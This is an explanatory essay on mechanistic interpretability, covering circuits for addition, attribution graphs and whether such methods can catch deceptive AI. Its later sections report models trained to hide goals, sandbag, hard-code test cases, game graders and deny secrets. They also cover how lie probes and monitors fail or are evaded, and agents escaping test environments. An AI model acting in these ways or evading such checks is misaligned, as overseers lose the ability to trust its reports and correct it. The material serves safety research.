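Researchers can explain how a few tiny networks work out their answers. For example, they have explained almost every step one small transformer takes to add two numbers. For large language models, they can trace parts of how the model gets from a question to an answer, but it is debatable whether those parts include anything that makes the models impressive.

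### Adding by rotation

The small transformer learned to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, by using waves. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it on a clock face with 113 numbers, from 0 to 112, and gave it the answers for 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it memorised those answers and did badly on the other pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it got nearly all the other pairs right, which showed that it had learned a general method.

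The method treats numbers as angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees. To add 8 and 7, turn the hand by 240 degrees and then by another 210. That makes 450 degrees, which is a full turn plus 90 degrees, so the hand points to 3. The network does much the same in three steps:

1. It turns the input numbers, a and b, into the cosines and sines of two angles, wa and wb. Here w = 2πk/113, and k sets how many full turns the hand makes in counting from 0 to 113.
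2. It combines these to get the cosine and sine of the total angle. For example, cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). A cosine is highest when the angle is zero, so the right answer gets the top score.

One hand would be hard to read on such a crowded dial because, with k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998. The network uses five hands that turn at different speeds (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up their scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours about −2.

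Nanda and colleagues tested this account by approximating the network's output scores with only the five cosines, which captured 95% of the variance. The approximation predicted the answers slightly better than the network did, so in this case the leftover 5% was noise. They also found that removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. Their explanation is about as close as anyone has come to the Deep Blue standard with a trained network.

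The task made the analysis much easier because it has only 12,769 possible inputs, so the researchers could check every one, and because mathematicians had already worked out the theory of waves. Even so, an explanation of one network may not fit another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that researchers who changed the training settings got different circuits for the same task. Three years after the original analysis, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) was still working out exactly how a trained network combines its waves and why training reliably produces them.

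### Attribution graphs

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published a method for tracing how a chatbot works out an answer without first guessing what kind of mathematics would describe it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influenced each other and the output on one prompt.

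The researchers begin by training a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder. An SAE reproduces a layer's activations, whereas the transcoder predicts what each MLP will add to them. Each of its features reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the prediction for that layer and every later one. For layer n, the prediction is

ŷₙ = W₁→ₙ a₁ + W₂→ₙ a₂ + … + Wₙ→ₙ aₙ

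where a₁ is the list of feature strengths at layer 1, and W₁→ₙ is the matrix that turns them into a contribution to layer n.

Putting these predictions in place of the real MLPs gives a replacement model. For a small 18-layer test model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The researchers used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, since the others were too easy. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features and an average reconstruction error of 21.7%.

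The replacement disagrees with the original too often to be a good guide on its own, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They measure the gap between each prediction and the real MLP's output, then add it back as a fixed quantity called an error node. They also copy the original's attention scores and hold them constant. These corrections force the replacement to give exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the explanation is right.

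Once attention is fixed, the link between two features equals the strength of the earlier feature times the weight that connects it to the later one. In an invented example, a "Texas" feature has strength 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, so it contributes 2. A "capital" feature contributes 3 and an error node contributes 1, for a total of 6. One sixth of the input to "say Austin" therefore comes from the error node, which nobody can interpret. Error nodes have links going out but none coming in, so researchers can't trace that part any further back.

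Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of links. The researchers delete the nodes with the least influence, which typically leaves about a tenth of them and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. They then group similar features by hand. Finally, they suppress or strengthen a group in the real model and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts. They need this step because the graph describes the replacement model, which might reach the same answer in a different way.

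### What Claude does with 36 + 59

When Haiku completed "36+59=", the graph showed several parallel routes. In one, which tracked rough size, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92. In another, which tracked only final digits, "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" led to "the sum ends in 5". The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

A feature for "6 plus 9" came between the digits and their sum, and it works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues show why the model needs such a step. A feature adds up its inputs and switches on if the total is high enough. Suppose one feature had to detect every pair that sums to 5, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its totals for those two pairs add up to the same amount as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because in both cases 1 and 2 come first and 3 and 4 come second. So if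 it switches on for both correct pairs, it must also switch on for at least one of the wrong ones.

The researchers then suppressed the features for a number ending in 6. The model answered 98, which has the same tens digit but the final digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. So the graph correctly predicted which part of the answer would change, but not always what it would change to.

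The "6 plus 9" feature was also active in text that wasn't about arithmetic. In a table of astronomical measurements, it helped predict that a period starting at minute 6 and lasting about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. In an academic citation, it helped predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* came out in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998 instead. This is good evidence that they found a piece of a general method rather than a trick for one prompt. They still don't know how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition.

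Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. When they traced how it reached 95 on this longer prompt, they found the same kinds of features as before instead of the schoolbook method. The model's account was partly right, since one route did combine the 6 and the 9, but it left out the estimate of 92.

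The model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, but its method for doing arithmetic came from small adjustments to its weights. Nothing in training forced the explanation to match the method, so the model could give a wrong explanation without lying. People therefore can't find out how a model works simply by asking it.

Arithmetic is also an unusually easy case. The researchers could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see exactly when each feature was active. They had made numerous mistakes when they labelled the same features from ordinary text, such as confusing "6 plus 9" with "the sum ends in 5". Nobody can list every case for a feature related to refusing a request, so mistakes in those labels are harder to catch.

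### One prompt in four

Lindsey and colleagues, who built the method, roughly estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they chose to try. They add that even their successes capture only a small fraction of what the model does, and that the published examples are a biased sample. Anthropic's announcement of the work, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, says that models' strategies "arrive inscrutable to us", and that the developers don't understand how models do most of what they do.

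Many of the failures involve attention. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer, "B", to a feature active just after option B. The graph didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer. Because the researchers hold the attention scores fixed, they can see what information moved from one word to another, but not why it moved.

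Unusual text also makes a model's computation harder to follow. In one test, a user asked for malware in a message with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

A third limitation is that the graphs show only active features. In their study of made-up answers, the researchers found "can't answer" features that are active by default and that familiar names switch off. Explaining why a model made up an answer requires knowing why those features were inactive, but the graph omits inactive features.

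### Improvements since then

Several groups have worked on attention. In a later article on its Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic extended the graphs to show which features cause the model to attend to a word. It calls this a significant improvement but says many questions remain. A team at Fudan University built replacement models that cover attention as well as MLPs. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets outsiders use them on a small open model. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for inspecting individual attention components.

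Progress on reducing the reconstruction error has been slower. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers. Their transcoder has a fixed total number of active features for each token but can assign more of them to the layers that are hardest to predict. It left 27.1% of the variance unexplained, compared with 32.2% for the usual method, and gave more complete graphs.

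Individual layers differ widely from the average. When every layer got the same number of features, the unexplained share was under 4% in the last layer but over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Zhuo and colleagues' method reduced that share by less than two percentage points in those middle layers. Lindsey and colleagues typically found the more abstract features in the middle of their graphs, so the method may be weakest in the layers people most want to use it on.

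In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid this kind of error by tracing a model's own neurons instead of learned features. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on matching verbs to subjects, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". When they held all but about 200 neurons at their average values, the model kept nearly all of its preference for the right verb. Holding those 200 at their averages instead removed nearly all of the preference.

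This circuit is surprisingly small, given how many researchers had given up on analyzing neurons. But a neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a list of 200 neurons shows where a computation happens without necessarily explaining it. Arora and colleagues got closer to an explanation in a second experiment, which asked the model for the capital of the state containing a given city. They found small groups of neurons that carried out steps such as going from the city to its state, and they changed the model's answer by altering those neurons.

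Researchers are also automating the slow work of reading graphs. *ADAG* (2026) groups the parts of a circuit and describes each group in plain language. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models for similar work, but tests them on one model and a limited set of tasks. It also groups features without using their position in the network. Automation could let researchers search through many more prompts.

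Outsiders have partly confirmed the original method. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* supports the claim that transcoders can discover interesting structure, but also hints that different tools may break the same mechanism into different parts. Someone would have to repeat the count with the new tools, preferably on prompts chosen in advance, to find out how much these improvements raise the one-in-four figure.

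### Ten steps at 90%

Small gaps matter more in a long computation. Suppose a model takes ten steps to reach an answer and researchers capture each step 90% of the time (an invented figure). If their misses are independent, they capture the whole chain with probability

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

or about 35% of the time. At 80% per step, the figure would be 11%. To capture the whole chain 90% of the time, they would need about 99% per step.

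The misses are probably not independent. The method failed at almost every word of the scrambled request for malware, so misses can come in clusters. At one extreme, researchers might capture all ten steps on 90% of prompts and none on the rest, which would give them the whole chain 90% of the time instead of 35%. At the other extreme, they might miss exactly one step on every prompt, with each step missed equally often, and never get the whole chain. In both cases, they would capture each step 90% of the time.

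One error can also cause others. If the replacement model gets one layer slightly wrong, the next layer receives inputs that the transcoder wasn't trained on, and the errors compound. Ameisen and colleagues could predict the effect of altering a feature reasonably well a few layers later, but much less well many layers later. If a feature is missing from the middle of a chain, people tracing backwards from the answer may not find the steps before it.

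Shorter chains are easier to capture in full. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path through the graph had 2.3 links with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. If each link had a 90% chance of being captured, the chance of capturing a typical path would be about 78% with the cross-layer transcoder and about 68% with the separate ones. But the shorter path may leave out some of what the model does. On a similar prompt, the separate transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other over several layers, which the cross-layer transcoder did not show.

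A model often reaches an answer by more than one route, so an explanation that misses one can still be useful for some purposes. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, Haiku connected "Dallas" to "Austin" both directly and through "Texas". Researchers who missed the direct connection could still explain much of the answer, but they would be wrong to think that blocking "Texas" must stop the model from saying "Austin".

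### Bible verses and decimals

Finding even one link can be useful. Transluce's researchers corrected Llama's answer that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9 by suppressing activity related to dates and Bible verses. They didn't need to explain how the digits had triggered that activity, or how Llama compares two decimals when it gets the answer right.

Yudkowsky applauded the fix but considered it a small step, partly because a very short ordinary program can compare decimals. A defender of his phrase could make the same point about most of the computations researchers have explained so far. Programmers could write code to add numbers, store facts about Dallas and match verbs to subjects long before anyone trained a transformer.

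### A market on new ideas

Yudkowsky turned this complaint into a question on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. Traders bet on whether, by the end of 2026, anyone will have found a useful pattern inside a large language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. Yudkowsky chose 2006 as an arbitrary date before the rise of deep learning, and he decides the outcome himself. In May 2026 he hadn't ruled, and traders put the chance of "yes" at 26%. That figure reflects both what they expect from research and how they expect him to judge it.

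Yudkowsky explains the question with a study in which researchers worked out where GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, stored the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in France. After they edited the model so that it treated the tower as being in Rome, it could give directions there from Berlin. He accepts that the researchers found the stored fact, but points out that they didn't explain how GPT-J gives directions. Early AI programmers could have written the fact as something like in(Eiffel-Tower, Rome).

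He also rules out several discoveries in advance. Map coordinates for the tower wouldn't count, because video games used them long before 2006. Statistical methods of the time, such as linear regression, and learning rules already known from neuroscience wouldn't count either. He wants to know about the patterns that let language models do what no program could do in 2006, such as invent funny jokes. A summary of a comment he made in January 2025 gives another example, "being able to talk like a person".

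Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* reports that language models represent numbers, days of the week and months as loops, and years as smooth curves. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) tend to break such a curve into pieces that look unrelated. For example, one curve arranged words by how well they rhyme with "door", but the SAE features along it had labels like "words beginning with Hor" and "legal opinion party labels". Someone who read only the labels would probably not guess that the features were related to rhyme.

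These curves may be important for understanding how models calculate, and they are a good reason not to expect models to represent every concept as a straight direction. But they probably don't meet Yudkowsky's test. If map coordinates don't count, a circle of months probably doesn't either. People have long arranged hours in a circle on clocks, and Goodfire compares the curves to familiar structures such as the colour wheel.

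Planning ahead in verse looks more promising, because no program in 2006 could write poetry as well as Claude. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and traced how it wrote the next one, which ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they added features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time.

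The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They don't know whether the model didn't plan in the others or their transcoder missed the features. Choosing a goal and working backwards from it is one of the oldest ideas in AI, and Lindsey and colleagues use its traditional name, backward chaining. An explanation of how the model finds a sensible and fairly graceful line that leads to "rabbit" would be new, but they haven't given one.

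A third candidate is the global workspace that Gurnee and colleagues reported finding with the Jacobian lens. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in the 1980s, so the general idea was familiar by 2006. The details of how a language model implements one could still be new. But because the discovery is named after an old theory, Yudkowsky could easily say that cognitive scientists already knew about it.

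The problem with the question is that a sceptic can object to any answer. To show that they understand a pattern, researchers have to describe it using ideas that people already have, and a sceptic can then call it a combination of old ideas. If they can't describe it that way, the sceptic can say that they don't understand it. For example, induction heads continue repeated patterns. If "Aunt Sally" appears in a story and "Aunt" appears again later, the heads find the earlier "Aunt" and copy the word that followed it. We could call this a new mechanism that researchers discovered in transformers, or a way of looking up the most similar past example, a method Yudkowsky excludes by name.

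He did list many of the exclusions in advance, which limits how far he can shift the criterion. Scientists also sometimes find things that nobody would call familiar, even though they explain them in ordinary words. For a stricter test, researchers could write the pattern they found into an ordinary program, without training it, and see whether the program could do something that no program could do in 2006. The explained methods for addition would fail this test because computers could already add. Rhyme planning would fail for now because nobody could write the rest of the program.

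Even if Yudkowsky rules "no", researchers may still know a lot about the familiar patterns inside language models. The ruling would also be hard to use as evidence for claim (e), that the contents are alien. Researchers might keep finding old ideas because models mostly use them, or because people notice the patterns they already know and leave the rest among the error nodes.

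## Can these methods tell whether a model is deceiving its developers?

To find out whether a system is planning to kill people, the question in item 25 of *AGI Ruin*, developers need a method that finds hidden plans and rarely raises false alarms. They can leave unrelated abilities, such as how the system writes jokes, unexplained. Researchers mostly test methods for finding hidden plans on models they have trained to keep a secret.

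### Looking for a planted goal

In 2025, Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game, in which teams examine a model without knowing what its trainers have hidden in it. They had trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training, and to refuse to admit this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden goal. The model also exploited biases that its trainers had held back. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) consider this some of the best evidence that a planted goal was real and not just memorised responses.

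The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that auditors need to read a model's internals. Marks and colleagues also introduced a text-only technique, in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. They used it because a model may have learned to keep its secret only when it speaks as the assistant. In another auditing game, however, access to text alone wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperform on tests.

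Four teams and one model are a very small sample, and people can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent to audit 56 models. They chose 14 hidden behaviours, such as secretly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or giving Anthropic researchers nothing but praise. They taught each behaviour in two ways, from example conversations or from documents describing it, and used two kinds of training to stop the models from confessing. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and usually had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted the audit as a success if any guess was right.

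| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Helper that writes the start of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Helper that has the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Helper that has the model continue plain text | 58.0% |

Steering, the only tool in the table that requires access to internals, made the agent worse. Steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on false leads. Other internal tools did better on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. The five internal tools raised the average success rate on those models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by about four percentage points on models with the stronger training.

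Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) helped in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and 8 of 16 with an SAE, but in 15 of 16 with either of two text-only helpers.

Part of the problem was that the agent didn't follow up on useful clues. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that handled only the test cases. The SAE showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a "tool-to-agent gap". A more capable auditor might learn more from the same readings, so the results don't show that the model's internals contained too little information.

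The text-only tools may also have been tested on unusually easy cases. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes a similar audit of models with planted biases. An agent chatting with a model caught its bias more often when the model put that bias into words more readily, with a correlation of 0.79, where 1 is perfect. A model that was better at keeping quiet about its bias would presumably be harder to catch this way.

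### Probes for lies

Developers can use a linear probe to look for lying in general, without having to guess what the model is hiding. In the best-known example, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on true and false statements paired with instructions to be honest or deceptive, and averaged its score over each reply. They reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive replies, with false alarms on 1% of ordinary ones.

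When Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the work, they found an apparent mistake in the code, which set the threshold so that 1% of *tokens* scored above it instead of 1% of *replies*. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%. Suppose there are 100 harmless replies. Of these, 97 have 1,000 tokens each, all scoring 0, and the other three have 10 tokens each and average scores of 3, 4 and 5. Only 30 of the 97,030 tokens score above 0, so a threshold just above 0 would flag about 0.03% of tokens but 3% of replies. To flag only 1% of replies, researchers would have to raise the threshold to at least 4, and the probe would then miss every lie with a lower score.

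Cooney and colleagues also tested whether probes that detect one kind of lie can detect another. They first told 31 models to lie about trivia, and the probes did fairly well, generally better on more capable models. Next, they trained 13 models to hide something. One model treated the user as a woman when it translated "I went to the bakery" into French, using the feminine form of "went", but when someone asked about the user's gender, it replied that it had no information. Its written reasoning included both the user's gender and a decision to deny knowing it.

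To compare detectors, the researchers averaged the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly passed, so guessing would score 0.5. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe fell from 0.85 on the models told to lie to 0.52 on the models trained to lie. A new probe, which read the activations while the model answered "did you lie in the last message?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The older probe still gave a random lie a higher score than a random honest answer 75% of the time, so it retained some of the relevant information. But its threshold, set using ordinary text, was in the wrong place for these lies.

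A language model that read the written reasoning did best, at 0.82. But Cooney and colleagues had discarded answers whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the model's secret belief, which favoured a detector that could read the reasoning. Such a detector would lose this advantage if a model planned without writing its plans down.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (*Telling FIBS*, 2026) got much better results by training more elaborate probes on about 153,000 labelled conversations. They tested the probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. On five of the eight, the probe scored a false denial higher than a true one 90.4% to 99.7% of the time. The worst result was 63%, for a model that deliberately did badly at maths.

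But the probe did little better than a simpler method. The researchers asked each model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". This separated false denials from true ones about 91% of the time in the median model, the same as the probe. The interrogators also asked about particular goals, including the real one, which someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know to ask about.

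One of the eight models had learned to promote a fictional cloud company, but only to business customers. When the instructions identified the user as a business customer, the probe flagged 94% of the model's false denials, with false alarms on 2% of true ones. When the instructions said the user was a free customer, it flagged only 2% of the same false denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it is told the user is a free customer. If so, those denials were not lies and the probe was correct not to flag them, but a developer who tested the model only with those instructions would still have missed the goal.

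Probes may be more useful for catching bad actions as they happen. In another test, Hollinsworth and colleagues gave AI agents an ordinary task and a hidden one that the user hadn't requested. They compared probes with a separate language model that read the agents' actions. With false alarms on 1% of harmless steps, the best probe for the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the hidden task began than the language model did. The probe also took far less compute to run. The researchers chose the thresholds using the test data, so the error rates could be worse on new tasks.

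A probe's results can depend heavily on how many false alarms people will accept. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsified information that caught 56.8% of cases with false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% with false alarms on 1%. Even 1% can be too many when real deception is rare, as in the earlier base-rate example. The probe read the activations of one model, GLM, as it processed transcripts written by another, Gemini. It therefore detected signs of falsehood in the text, not an internal representation in Gemini that the information was false.

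Probes can also respond to the form of a sentence. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) cites evidence that linear probes often fail when statements change from affirmative to negative, because "The sky is green" and "The sky is not blue" produce similar activity. A probe trained mostly on affirmative statements might therefore label a statement a lie because it contains "not".

### Why researchers have so few real lies

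To measure how often a detector is wrong, researchers need examples they know are deceptive and examples they know are honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that such examples don't yet exist for the kind of deception that matters most, where a model tries to create a false belief in order to achieve a goal.

Some deceptive behaviour is only a reflex. A dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden without thinking about what its owner believes, whereas a poker player who bluffs would stop if the opponent were certain to call. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have no plan to mislead her. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by varying the situation and checking whether the model adapts to what the other person believes, but this takes a lot of work for each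 example.

Researchers often get a model to lie by putting it in a story, but the model may then be playing a character. A prompt can also change what the model believes, so a statement that looks like a lie may be sincere. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' 96% figure came from role-playing scenarios, and it isn't clear how well even a correct error rate for those scenarios would apply to a model that lied for its own purposes.

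Even a model trained to lie may not believe that what it says is false. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of secret-keeping models that other researchers had released, and found little evidence that most of the models believed the opposite of what they said. Sheshadri and colleagues thought their models knew about their hidden behaviours because the models had confessed before being trained not to. But Sheshadri and colleagues built these models mainly from Llama 3.3 70B, and Cooney and colleagues found that the ordinary version of Llama falsely confessed to four of the behaviours on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. A confession from a model built on Llama is therefore fairly weak evidence that it knows about its behaviour.

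Testing these methods is also circular, because researchers can't prove that a model is lying without finding out what it believes, which requires some kind of lie detector. Their test sets therefore leave out lies that no existing method can detect, and those may be the most dangerous.

Real incidents could help test these methods because they are more realistic than a planted secret. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that in 2026, AI agents escaped from their test environments, hacked companies and governments, and tried to mislead people. But someone still has to work out whether the agent in each case intended to deceive anyone, and Cooney and colleagues say there is no principled way to generalise from the cases people have caught to more capable models.

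Smith and colleagues discuss several ways around these problems. One, which both Cooney's and Hollinsworth's teams used, is to look for statements the model believes to be false, whatever its motive for making them. This makes the labels more reliable, but a detector built this way could miss a model that misled people by saying only true things.

### What companies conclude from their own models

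Developers already use evidence from a model's internals when they assess it before release. *Section 4a*, a third party's summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that when the model took harmful or forbidden actions, Anthropic regularly found internal activity related to breaking rules, concealment and manipulation, even when the model's written reasoning showed no sign of it. Sometimes the model also seemed to be considering how a grader would score its work, and how to hide what it had done, without writing this down.

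This is evidence that researchers can learn something relevant about deception. Someone who read only the model's text would have missed these signs. However, like the "unsafe and risky code" feature, a concept of concealment might be active either because the model is hiding something or because it is deciding not to. Anthropic found no coherent harmful goals in the model but said that some risk remained. Anthropic can find evidence of deception with these methods, but when it finds none, we don't know how much deception it would have missed.

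Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 shows how a safety verdict can depend on earlier ones. Its summary says that Opus 5 has no new worrying properties and isn't more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low risk. This is reasonable if the verdict on Fable 5 was right, but finding no new problems in Opus 5 would be much less reassuring if Anthropic had missed a hidden goal in Fable 5.

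An outside review, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, makes a similar criticism of an earlier model's assessment. The reviewer thinks some of the card's reassuring conclusions depend on comparisons or tests that Anthropic's own findings put in doubt. The reviewer also praises the card as thorough and honest about its limits, and doesn't claim the model is unsafe.

### Does training against a detector hide the problem?

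Yudkowsky's claim (d) was that training against a detector partly removes bad thoughts and partly hides them. Smith and colleagues describe a model that training rewarded for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically instead. In a 2025 paper that Hollinsworth and colleagues cite, Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave concluded that training with lie detectors "can induce honesty or evasion".

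So evasion is possible but not inevitable. The loan monitor read text, and a probe might be easier or harder to evade. Cooney and colleagues didn't train any models against their detectors, but consider doing so an important next step. Until researchers do more of this, an error rate measured on models that had no reason to evade a detector will probably be too low for models that do.

### Nanda's case for modest expectations

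Nanda used to think interpretability was a realistic way to make powerful AI highly reliable, and perhaps the only way. The argument is that a clever enough AI can say whatever its developers want to hear, but would find it much harder to fake its thoughts. He rejected this view in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a May 2025 post responding partly to Amodei's essay.

Nanda thinks the argument applies a higher standard to behavioural tests than to interpretability. A model's behaviour can fool testers, but the methods for reading internals also have deep problems, including superposition and the errors in even the best tools. Proving that something is absent is especially hard. If researchers search a network for a deceptive mechanism and find nothing, they may have missed it, and he doesn't know whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the network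 to be sure.

He uses "highly reliable" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He doubts that any current approach will achieve this for AI much smarter than people. He is less sure what would happen if many AI researchers worked on the problem, and admits that forecasting research is difficult.

Nanda still wants interpretability as one layer of defence among several. Suppose each layer misses 20% of dangerous plans. If the misses are independent, two layers together miss 4% and five miss about 0.03%, which would meet his standard. If every layer misses the same plans, five are no better than one. Interpretability is useful because its mistakes may differ from those of behavioural tests. But a very capable AI might look for a plan that defeats all the layers at once, so the figures for independent misses are not reliable.

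He would probably prioritize having another model read the AI's written reasoning. One commenter on his post objected that the most dangerous systems may reason in a form that people can't read. Hollinsworth and colleagues add that developers have accidentally put training pressure on models' written reasoning several times, and that models are getting better at working without it. If these trends continue, methods that read activations will become more valuable even if they don't improve.

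Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had already made SAE research a lower priority, and by December 2025 it had also moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) argues for choosing tasks that are connected to a concrete safety goal and that researchers can check on today's models. Nanda was influenced by Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering worked better than complex methods. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he called himself "a big convert to probes", which he described as boring but effective. Robert Wiblin, who introduced the interview, summarised Nanda's view as being that the most ambitious form of interpretability is "probably dead".

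### The case for aiming higher

Some people think modest methods will fail when they matter most. Smith and colleagues note that people often argue that only a model's internals could reveal a capable schemer, an argument Nanda rejected. A commenter on Nanda's post added that companies put much more work into making a chatbot sound friendly than researchers put into their test models. So text-only methods may perform better in experiments such as AuditBench than they would on a commercial model.

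Knowing what a model believes could also be more informative than catching it in one bad act. Cooney and colleagues point out that a single dangerous action may be a mistake the model is unlikely to repeat, whereas evidence that it also had a harmful goal would be a reason to expect more such actions. They think a model would probably need to be aware of such a goal in many situations to carry out a complicated plan. That would give researchers many chances to detect the goal, but they would need a much more reliable detector than any they have now.

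Amodei also points out that people currently discover jailbreaks one at a time, by trying them. He argues that if developers could see what dangerous knowledge a model had and how prompts reached it, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically. Better probes for known attacks wouldn't achieve that.

Another commenter answered Nanda's question about how much of a network researchers must understand. If they understood 99.9% of it, the commenter suggested, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, including any deceptive mechanism in it. They then wouldn't have to prove that the missing 0.1% was harmless. If the remaining model were still capable enough, it could help them understand more of the network or supervise the original.

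A commenter replied that existing explanations cover more like 20% to 50% of the tiny parts of models they address, and questioned what "understand" means. The exact strengths of the features in an SAE's reconstruction can carry information that the features' labels don't mention, so a harmful mechanism could survive in the part that researchers thought they understood. Even if researchers understood each piece, thousands of pieces might do something unexpected together.

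Running only the part of a model that a company understands would also currently leave it with a much weaker model. GPT-4 got much worse at predicting text when it ran on an SAE's reconstructions, and the company's competitors could keep running their full models.
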